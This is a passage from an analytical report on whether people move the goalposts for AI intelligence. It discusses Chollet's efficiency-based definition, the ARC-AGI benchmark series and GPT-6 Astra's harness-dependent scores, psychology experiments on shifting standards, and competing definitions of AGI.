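*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, gives the fullest defense of revising skill-based tests and directly answers McCorduck's complaint. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which makes chess skill good evidence of intelligence in people. The inference fails for a machine because its makers can build knowledge of the game into it or give it far more practice than any person could get. Chollet calls this buying skill. He argues that people who credit a chess program with intelligence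 are confusing the program with the process that produced it, in which the programmers did the learning.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so skill at any single task, however high, is never enough to show intelligence. The measure depends on the range of tasks considered, how far each task differs from what the system has already met, the knowledge it started with, and the experience it needed. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after fifty games and the other after fifty thousand, the first is more intelligent under this definition.

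This reason is independent because it would have applied to chess in 1950. It also lets a critic reject any test of skill, so anyone who relies on it should offer a test of efficiency instead. Chollet did so in the same paper, with a set of puzzles that later became ARC-AGI-1.

The definition also has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Efficiency also matters much less for judging whether a system is dangerous than for judging whether it is intelligent. A system that needed a million examples to learn how to break into computers can do as much damage as one that needed ten.

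A second argument for revision is that people chose the early tests by what they themselves found hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Because people see and move without noticing but find abstract reasoning hard, they mistake their own effort for a measure of a task's difficulty. Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, remarked that early AI researchers had taken intelligence to be whatever highly educated scientists found challenging, such as chess and symbolic integration.

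If Moravec was right, the early proxies were wrong in a predictable direction, and people had reason to distrust them nine years before Kasparov lost his match. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox predicts anything. He thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, which would make human and machine difficulty look more opposed than they are. Even if he is right, the fact that people find a task hard is poor evidence that a machine needs general intelligence to do it.

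Bailey's *Reframing the "AI Effect"* puts the case for revision more simply. It argues that some tasks people thought would need strong AI, at or above the human level, turned out to be possible with weak AI, built for one narrow purpose. This is a fair description of chess. But Bailey adds that reclassifying a task implies nothing about progress towards strong AI, and that can't be true as a general rule. If every task becomes a weak-AI task as soon as a program does it, then no set of tasks, however large, could ever show that an AI is strong. Ben made the same mistake when he went back to 0.1 after every pass.

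### Understanding how a system works

People also discount an achievement because they can see how the machine did it. When they say "it's only search" or "it's only statistics", they may mean that a system with no wider ability could have passed in the same way. Ana learned this from the programmer, and it makes a pass weaker evidence of wider ability. They may also mean that the process, once explained, doesn't look like thinking, which changes none of the probabilities in Ana's calculation.

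McDermott replied to Deep Blue's critics that a person's neurons would look just as blind, and his reply applies to this second meaning. If neuroscientists one day trace every step by which a poet writes a poem, nobody should conclude that poets don't think. In Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, Scott Alexander suspects that intelligence always consists of parts that don't seem intelligent. If so, a full explanation would disqualify every candidate for intelligence, including people.

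Knowing how a system works is still useful because it suggests where the system might fail. Mitchell pointed out that AlphaGo could not cope with a similar game under different rules, a limitation that followed from how it had learned. That failure, rather than the explanation of how AlphaGo works, is the evidence that it is narrow.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet's puzzles are an unusually good case for studying the difference between revising a test and moving the goalposts, because the same people have replaced them twice and published their reasons. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet runs with Mike Knoop and others, now maintains the series. It defines AGI as a system that can learn anything people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

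In ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, and they require only basic concepts such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Chollet wanted to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about something new, rather than stored knowledge.

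For years, methods that worked on other tasks did poorly on the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score rose only from 20% to about 34%. A 2024 contest raised it to 55.5%. The organizers' report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), took the fact that the benchmark remained unbeaten as "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Within weeks, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 76%, and then 88% with far more computing, which cost an estimated $20,000 per puzzle.

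Anyone who counts failure on a test as evidence must also count success, and ARC Prize mostly did. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version of the benchmark, credits o3 and its predecessor o1 as the first systems based on language models to show fluid intelligence above zero.

The designers of ARC-AGI-2 started on it in late 2021, when the winning score from the only contest so far was about 20%. Its release in March 2025 looks like moving the goalposts because it came three months after o3's result, but the designers already had reason to distrust the first version in 2021. Between them, the entries to the 2020 contest had solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs. A second fault grew worse over time, as four contests reused the same 100 hidden puzzles and disclosed an estimated 10,000 scores, each of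 which gave entrants a little information about what worked. Both faults would have mattered whether or not o3 passed.

The new puzzles kept the format but combined several interacting rules, and Chollet and colleagues tested them on more than 400 people. The public release of OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By the end of the year, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 with outside software that repeatedly improved its answers. The commentator Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% on both tests in 2026.

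Work on the third version also began early. ARC Prize ran a preview contest in the summer of 2025, long before any system had mastered the second version. In January 2026 the foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed the abilities the new version would require, including exploration, planning, memory and goal setting. Two months later *ARC-AGI-3* added that the older versions were vulnerable to targeted training. A developer can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this until it has covered most of the possible puzzles. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not.

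Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. While solving a puzzle given as a grid of numbers, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colors, but the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor the benchmark's name. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised the model's score. Passes on the first two versions are therefore a clear example of results that are not independent, since practice on one format would help with both.

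ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the system takes *a*, the level score is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap for systems that beat the baseline. A system that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A system that won every game in three times the baseline number of moves would score about 11%, so Alberto is wrong to infer from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% that it won fewer than one game in ten.

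ARC Prize has already relaxed this rule once. When the benchmark launched, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. The April version of the foundation's paper uses the middle-ranked player among those who finished the level (for example, the third of five), which is usually easier to match.

| Version | Task | Early score | Later scores |
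|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | 20% (2020 contest) | 88% (o3 preview, 2024); over 90% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several interacting rules | 3% (o3, 2025) | 54% (Gemini 3 Pro with added software, 2025); over 90% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.5% (Opus 4.6, 2026) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 30.2% (Claude Opus 5), 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra), all 2026 |

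Scores on each version of ARC-AGI start low partly because of how the puzzles are chosen. ARC Prize (2025) summed up its rule as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A test built from tasks that current systems cannot do will start near zero however capable those systems are, so the first score is weak evidence of how far they are from AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months.

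### Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows a model each state of the game, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes a model writes down and discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it grows too long.

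OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh at every move and could no longer see its earliest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the conclusion, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later pointed the same way.

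The foundation had originally kept harnesses out of its official results for the good reason that a harness's builders can supply the skill being tested, much as Chollet says programmers do in chess. With a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few of the games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, replying to OpenAI, kept the ban on harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that the settings and costs are reported. This exception fits the original reason for the ban, and he made it before anyone knew Astra's score.

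Which figure to use depends on the comparison. For comparing models tested the same way, the relevant scores are Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared 99.9% with 7.8%, although those scores came from different set-ups. For a comparison with people, 99.9% is more appropriate, because the human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

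Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, far above its best result with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledged that this had not happened. By the benchmark's measure, Astra learns new games more efficiently than people do.

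That measure is narrower than Chollet's definition because it counts moves within a game but ignores computation and training. A model that had practiced on a million similar games would look efficient by this measure, and outsiders cannot inspect Astra's training data to rule out such practice. The hidden games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful. ARC Prize chose to count only moves and explained why before Astra existed, so it could not fairly reject that measure now without new evidence that Astra had trained on similar games.

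ARC Prize calls the result a step change but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, although the benchmark's name suggests that it would. Its other reasons for not claiming AGI, already apparent in March, are that the games are tightly bounded and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

The series does less well on whether ordinary people would pass. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of about ten people finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. A system can therefore score well below 100% and still do better than most individuals.

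*ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". The foundation has changed its tests but kept the same definition of AGI, so the gap can shrink, and eventually close, while the standard stays fixed. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that the foundation plans a fourth and a fifth version, and that the field can declare AGI once ARC runs out of gaps to test. This endpoint is loose because it depends on designers failing to think of another gap.

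For its next generation of tests, ARC Prize is considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better versions of itself, and open-ended innovation. Few people could do well at either. The foundation could justify such tests by saying that its definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire, including rare ones, but it would have to give up its rule that tests be easy for ordinary people. That rule has been its best protection against the charge of moving the goalposts.

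## Experiments on how people shift the standard

Psychologists can measure how common it is for ordinary people to shift the standard, which reversals like Hofstadter's and Johnson's don't show. The most direct experiment would ask people whether a task takes intelligence, show half of them a machine that succeeds at it and the other half a machine that fails, and then ask everyone again. The studies below instead measure related things, such as what people consider essential to being human, how they judge art, how they sort colored dots, and how much of a mind they attribute to machines.

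### What people call essential to being human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in reactions to AI when AlphaGo was beating the best go players. They noticed that people discussing the news sounded defensive and kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do. Their paper *The AI Effect* (2023) reports five studies with 5,111 participants. It starts from social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with other groups. Santoro and Monin suspected that AI had become one of those groups.

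They drew up a list of 20 human attributes, which Simmons (2023) prints in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, an article for Stanford's business school. They thought AI shared ten of these, including doing computations, using language, using logic and remembering things. They considered the other ten distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, being moral, feeling love and having a personality. To check this division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, even on computation, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

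In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential.

Further studies tested two other explanations: people might react this way whenever they think of something non-human in human terms, or they might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. In the last study, participants didn't read an article about AI and were told only that it was advancing. Monin told Simmons that the distinctive attributes became more important every time the researchers mentioned advances in AI.

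Neither Simmons nor the researchers' summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, gives the size of the effect. With about 400 people in each group, an experiment will usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of the ratings), so the effect could be reliable but still small.

Santoro and Monin also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes they share with AI, but people who had read about AI considered logic and language just as essential to being human as people who hadn't.

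The failed prediction matters because it is the part of the study closest to the AI effect as this report defines it. Santoro and Monin use the term differently, for a change in beliefs about human nature. They did not ask participants whether a particular system was intelligent, and a participant could consistently rate love as more essential to humans while thinking AlphaGo highly intelligent. The participants gave some attributes more weight without dropping any, whereas a critic who says that chess never required thought is dropping one.

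The participants also read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely familiar. Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use these tools every day still feel threatened by AI's advances.

### Judging art

Art provides a better test of whether people change a standard, because judging art requires them to apply one. *Moving the Goal Posts*, a preprint on judgments of creative work, compared Reddit art forum discussions and reviews on the art site Artnet from before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, writers gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. Many other things changed over the same period, so the preprint also reports an experiment. Some participants evaluated an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one. When rating the human-made one, they gave such criteria more weight than participants who saw only human-made sculptures.

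The experiment shows that encountering a machine's work caused people to change their criteria. But the participants applied the new criteria to a person's sculpture. They may have been looking for what human art offers now that machines make art too, without withdrawing any credit they had given the machine.

In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) found that people rated the same artwork as less creative when they believed an AI had made it. The difference was larger among people who considered creativity uniquely human. This fits Tesler's view that people protect an ability they regard as their own.

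The label may be a legitimate reason to judge a work differently. Someone who thinks creativity lies partly in how an artist works, and not only in the result, learns something relevant from the label, as a buyer does on learning that a painting is a copy. The experiments also compare two labels at one time, so they show a double standard, or at least a standard that takes the maker into account, but they do not show that the standard rose because machines improved.

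### When examples become rarer or commoner

Standards can also shift when nobody's pride is at stake. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end. For some students, this share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at half did not change their judgments.

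"Blue" is a vague term, and the shift occurred in the middle of the range, where the borderline cases are. It happened even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent students.

The same thing happened with more complex concepts. In one task, participants judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was threatening. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see faces they had earlier judged harmless as threatening. In another task, participants acted as members of an ethics board reviewing 240 research proposals. When unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

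Only one of the seven studies made examples more common. In that study, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, and participants became less likely to call an in-between dot blue. The analysis included just 22 students, some of whom were in the comparison group that saw no increase. Levari and colleagues did not try making threatening faces or unethical proposals more common.

Nobody in these experiments judged an AI system, so applying the results to AI is an inference. If people use "intelligent" the way the students used "blue", a borderline system will have to do more to be called intelligent as impressive systems become more common. If they use "dangerous" the same way, a borderline danger will look less dangerous once clear dangers are common.

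Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* discusses range-frequency theory, one explanation of how people shift the standard. According to the theory, people judge a thing partly by its position between the lowest and highest examples they have met, and partly by its rank among them. Suppose a program scores 60 for ability when known programs range from 0 to 80, and it beats eight of the ten others. Its position in the range is 60/80, or 0.75, and its rank is 0.8. If both count equally, people judge it at about 0.78 out of 1. A few years later, the best program scores 120, and the old one beats only three of ten. Its position is now 0.5 and its rank 0.3, so people judge the same program at 0.4.

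For AI, both parts of the calculation would lower an older system's rating, because new systems are more numerous and also better than any before them. A person who judged this way would sincerely find last year's model unimpressive, without any independent reason for the change. But the best available system would still score high on both parts, so this mechanism doesn't explain why critics deny that it is intelligent.

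The dot experiments also didn't tell people whether their answers were right, as often happens in real life. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had 51 people sort dots both with and without feedback after each answer. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as in the earlier experiments, but fewer of them blue with feedback.

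Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are answering "no" and compensate by answering "yes" slightly more often. People with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become stricter. Searchers in simulated baggage screening show the same strictness and miss more guns and knives when these are rare.

Nobody can tell a person whether a chatbot is really intelligent, so judgements of intelligence resemble the task without feedback. Judgements of danger sometimes do get feedback, because people can see whether harm follows. If most warnings about AI pass without visible harm, people may count them as false alarms and grow reluctant to call anything dangerous, whereas they may grow more willing if harm often follows. The latter possibility is especially speculative, since Lyu and colleagues made the target rarer but never more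 common. The prediction that more examples will make danger look ordinary is therefore less secure than the same prediction about intelligence.

It is also uncertain how far results about dots apply to social questions. Albrecht and Spektor point to research that found the shift in judgements of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that the shift depends on what people already believe about the subject.

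### People who grant more to machines

Some experiments have found the opposite of the AI effect. While preparing the study in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) told 374 British participants about OmegaAI, a fictional system built to help develop vaccines. In one version, skeptical experts tested the system and found it had identified a promising vaccine within minutes. In the other, its answers made almost no biological sense. Participants rated the successful system's intelligence at 5.42 on a seven-point scale and the failed one's at 3.60. They also placed the successful system above the average human.

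The success raised OmegaAI's intelligence rating by almost two points, or 1.22 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for a psychology experiment. If people defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done, the rating should not have risen at all. But the story described the system as intelligent and had experts vouch for it, and Myers and Everett used the ratings mainly to check that participants had taken this in. Participants also had no time to get used to the achievement. The result shows that people will call a machine intelligent when they first hear of a success, but not whether they still would after a year of seeing it done.

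Danger ratings moved less predictably. OmegaAI's success lowered them slightly, from 4.39 to 4.07, though the statistical evidence for this drop was weak. In a similar study with 331 participants, Myers and Everett described AI in general as either likely to surpass human intelligence or never able to match it. Participants rated the more capable AI as more dangerous, at 5.08 compared with 4.05. People evidently respond to what an ability appears to be for as well as how great it is, and OmegaAI's ability to design vaccines sounds helpful.

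Contact with language models can also lead people to attribute more mind to them, as an early preprint, *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023), reported. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) questioned people before and after they saw a model's responses. Afterwards, people gave higher ratings to their own capacities to act and to feel, but considered those capacities less uniquely human.

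This seems to contradict Santoro and Monin, whose participants put more emphasis on what sets humans apart. The two results can both be true, because an attribute such as breathing can be essential to humans without being unique to them. But they conflict with any simple account in which people respond to a capable machine by distinguishing humans more sharply from machines. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines showed social and emotional skills, people credited them with a more humanlike mind, and then rated actual people as less human and closer to the machines. When the machines had abilities incompatible with being human, people instead contrasted humans with them.

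Repeated surveys measure how opinion changes outside the laboratory. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers of 1,232 American adults in late 2021 with those of a new sample of 1,169, who were asked the same questions in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The 2023 respondents attributed more mental capacities to AI, felt more moral concern for it and felt more threatened by it. One in five believed that some existing AI was sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

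In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues used a less direct question. In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about a thousand Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their answer. Software scored the nearly 12,000 usable metaphors, partly by how naturally "he" or "she" could replace "AI" in them, so "AI is a teacher" scores as more human than "AI is a library". Human-likeness rose by 34% over the period and warmth by 41%. They report no such rise for competence, which is closer to intelligence.

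That difference matters because attributing feelings to a machine isn't the same as attributing intelligence to it. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) separates emotion and consciousness from reasoning and planning. Part of the rise in the surveys may be the ELIZA effect. A person could see a chatbot as warmer and more human while becoming less impressed by its reasoning.

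People's initial ratings of AI were also low. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) had 975 people rate 26 entities, including several AI systems. On average, they placed AI's ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and ants, and considered ChatGPT no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. Because these are averages, a sizeable minority may still believe that some AI is sentient. But rating a system that writes essays and software below an ant at planning and acting is a striking example of withholding credit. A single survey can't show whether people once set a lower standard.

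The evidence doesn't support the AI effect as a general law of psychology. News of AI's progress makes people value other human qualities more, and a machine's involvement lowers their opinion of a work of art, but no study here found people withdrawing the word "intelligent" from an ability because a machine had acquired it. The public attributed more of a mind to machines over time, on average, at least until 2024. Shifting the standard may still be common among people who already believe strongly that some ability is uniquely human, as the results of Millet and colleagues on creativity suggest. To find out, researchers would have to question the same individuals over several years, since the average can rise while a committed minority keeps raising its standard.

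## What "AGI" has meant, and one system judged by each definition

Researchers coined the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), whereas the word "intelligent" got its meaning from ordinary use. They could therefore have fixed a standard for AGI in advance, but they have defined it in many ways. In September 2026, the same system met some of these definitions and fell short of others.

### Where the term came from

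Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The term did not catch on. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book came out in 2007, which is probably why Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* dates the term to about that year. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, dates it to 1997.

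Most programs of the time did one thing, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam, and Goertzel's circle wanted a name for programs that could do many. He recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that people thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was "a nutcase". He and his co-editor, Cassio Pennachin, described an AGI as a program that solves a variety of problems in different domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, includes their wording in a list of rival definitions. Their definition sets no level of ability, human or otherwise, but it does require feelings. Most later definitions leave feelings out, and nobody knows how to test for them in a machine.

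Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence more precisely in 2007 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula adds up an agent's expected success in every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, and the scale has no threshold for generality. Goertzel still considers the human level "an arbitrary point", because he sees no reason to think people are the peak of intelligence.

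### The main definitions

Most later definitions set the threshold at human level, but they differ on which humans and which tasks. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The comparison is with people doing their jobs, so a system that does the same work in half the time outperforms them even if it has no new ideas. "Highly autonomous" implies reliability, since a system that needs someone to check every step isn't very autonomous. The definition doesn't mention learning on the job, although many jobs would be hard to do well without it.

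The Charter doesn't say whether physical work counts. Suppose physical tasks make up 40% of the value of all work and a system can do none of them. To outperform people at more than half of all work, it must outperform them at more than 50/60, or about 83%, of the rest, compared with more than 50% if physical work doesn't count. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell recalls that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

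Changing one word of a definition can also change the standard. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) paraphrases OpenAI's definition as covering *all* economically valuable work. Under that version, a system would not qualify if people still did better in even one occupation.

In 2023 Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a scale that rates generality and performance separately. Deep Blue, for example, was strong but narrow, while an early language model was general but weak. As Todd explains, a general system is "competent" if it matches the median skilled person and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile. At the top of the scale, a superintelligent system outperforms everyone. The scale counts planning, self-evaluation and learning new skills, but not physical tasks.

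The word "skilled" raises the standard a lot. If one adult in a hundred can read Finnish, a system that translates it as well as the median Finnish reader does better than 99.5% of all adults but only just reaches the competent level for that task. Legg and his co-authors asked for "a wide range" of tasks without saying how wide, so two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a system is competent overall.

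*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, replaced the wide range with a fixed list of ten abilities. It requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying how people's scores on many mental tests correlate. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives the ten as general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth ten points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, or 58% according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. GPT-5 was close to the human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but far below it in speed, memory, vision and hearing.

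This list has no separate category for physical skill or reliability. It includes learning on the job under long-term memory storage, where current systems did especially badly. Because the total is a simple average, a system that couldn't store new memories but had full marks everywhere else would still score 90%. A person with that profile would need constant care, so 90% may be much further from AGI than it looks.

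The tests also come from research on people, and people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Chollet's objection to chess applies here too, because a machine's makers may have produced the skill by training for it. Still, the score is unusually useful in an argument about moving goalposts, because its 33 authors endorsed the standard before anyone knew how later systems would do. They include Yoshua Bengio, who has warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, and Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models will lead to AGI.

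Other definitions compare AI with the best specialists. AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses several milestones instead of the word "AGI". An "automated coder" could replace an AI company's entire software engineering staff, and a "superhuman AI researcher" could fully automate AI research. The milestone closest to automating all expert work is an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Physical work doesn't count. Learning and reliability count indirectly, because an expert who never learned from mistakes would not stay at the top for long. No human meets this standard, since nobody is a top expert in everything. That would disqualify it as a test for thought, but AI Futures uses its milestones to mark the points at which AI could transform research and the economy.

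In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) require much less. They assume that people have general intelligence and look for the kind of evidence that would persuade us a person had it. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier consists of gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, but few people ever make one, so Chen and colleagues don't require it of machines. They concluded in February 2026 that the leading language models had already reached the middle tier.

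### Judging GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It can write software, prove theorems, and operate ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard. Astra is general in the oldest sense of "AGI", which meant the opposite of a narrow program. Toner says the first ChatGPT was also general in this sense in 2022, and thinks the term stopped being useful at that point.

The Charter's definition requires a comparison with people at work, which most of the published results lack. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives credit for partly finished tasks. It took about 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, the score rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. These are large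 gains in a short time, but without an experienced office worker's score on the same tasks, they don't show whether Astra outperforms one.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes closer. Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, which is odd for a company whose definition of AGI is economic. Even a high score would cover only self-contained tasks on a computer, not whole jobs, let alone physical ones.

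Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself and that it lacks a creative spark. Under the Charter, his remark counts partly in Astra's favor, because doing an expert's work faster is one way to outperform the expert. Astra may outperform people at a good deal of office work, but nobody has shown that it does so at most economically valuable work.

Applying DeepMind's scale requires knowing a system's percentile among skilled people on each of many tasks. Astra very probably exceeds the median professional in mathematics and much of programming. For other work, the evidence is older or missing. Early in 2026, Todd judged that the best systems were still worse than almost all humans at projects lasting more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with people who try to cheat them, and learning from long experience. Astra's results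 on computer use suggest that his judgment about websites is out of date. The announcement includes no comparable result for managing a contractor over several weeks. Astra could reasonably count as competent if the range of tasks is moderately wide, but not if it must include nearly everything an ordinary professional does in a month.

Hendrycks and colleagues' page listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, before Astra came out. A score for Astra would depend heavily on how the testers treated memory. An experimental setting in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, lets Astra keep notes as its working record fills up and search earlier parts of that record. A tester who allowed the notes would presumably score it much higher on long-term memory than one who did not.

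Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, regards that as an implementation detail. He says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the real question is whether the system learns from its users and adapts to their needs. He is right if the question is about work, since a forgetful employee who keeps excellent notes may do the job well. It's less clear that keeping notes is the same as acquiring a skill, since a person can read everything a violinist has written about practice and still be unable to play.

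The question of what to test applies to other software added to a model, as well as to notes. TechRepublic reports that Nvidia reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by giving Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30% without help, elaborate memory and tools. Some people conclude that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and only needs the right software around it. Todd replies that building this software is a large part of the challenge, so AGI doesn't exist until somebody has built it.

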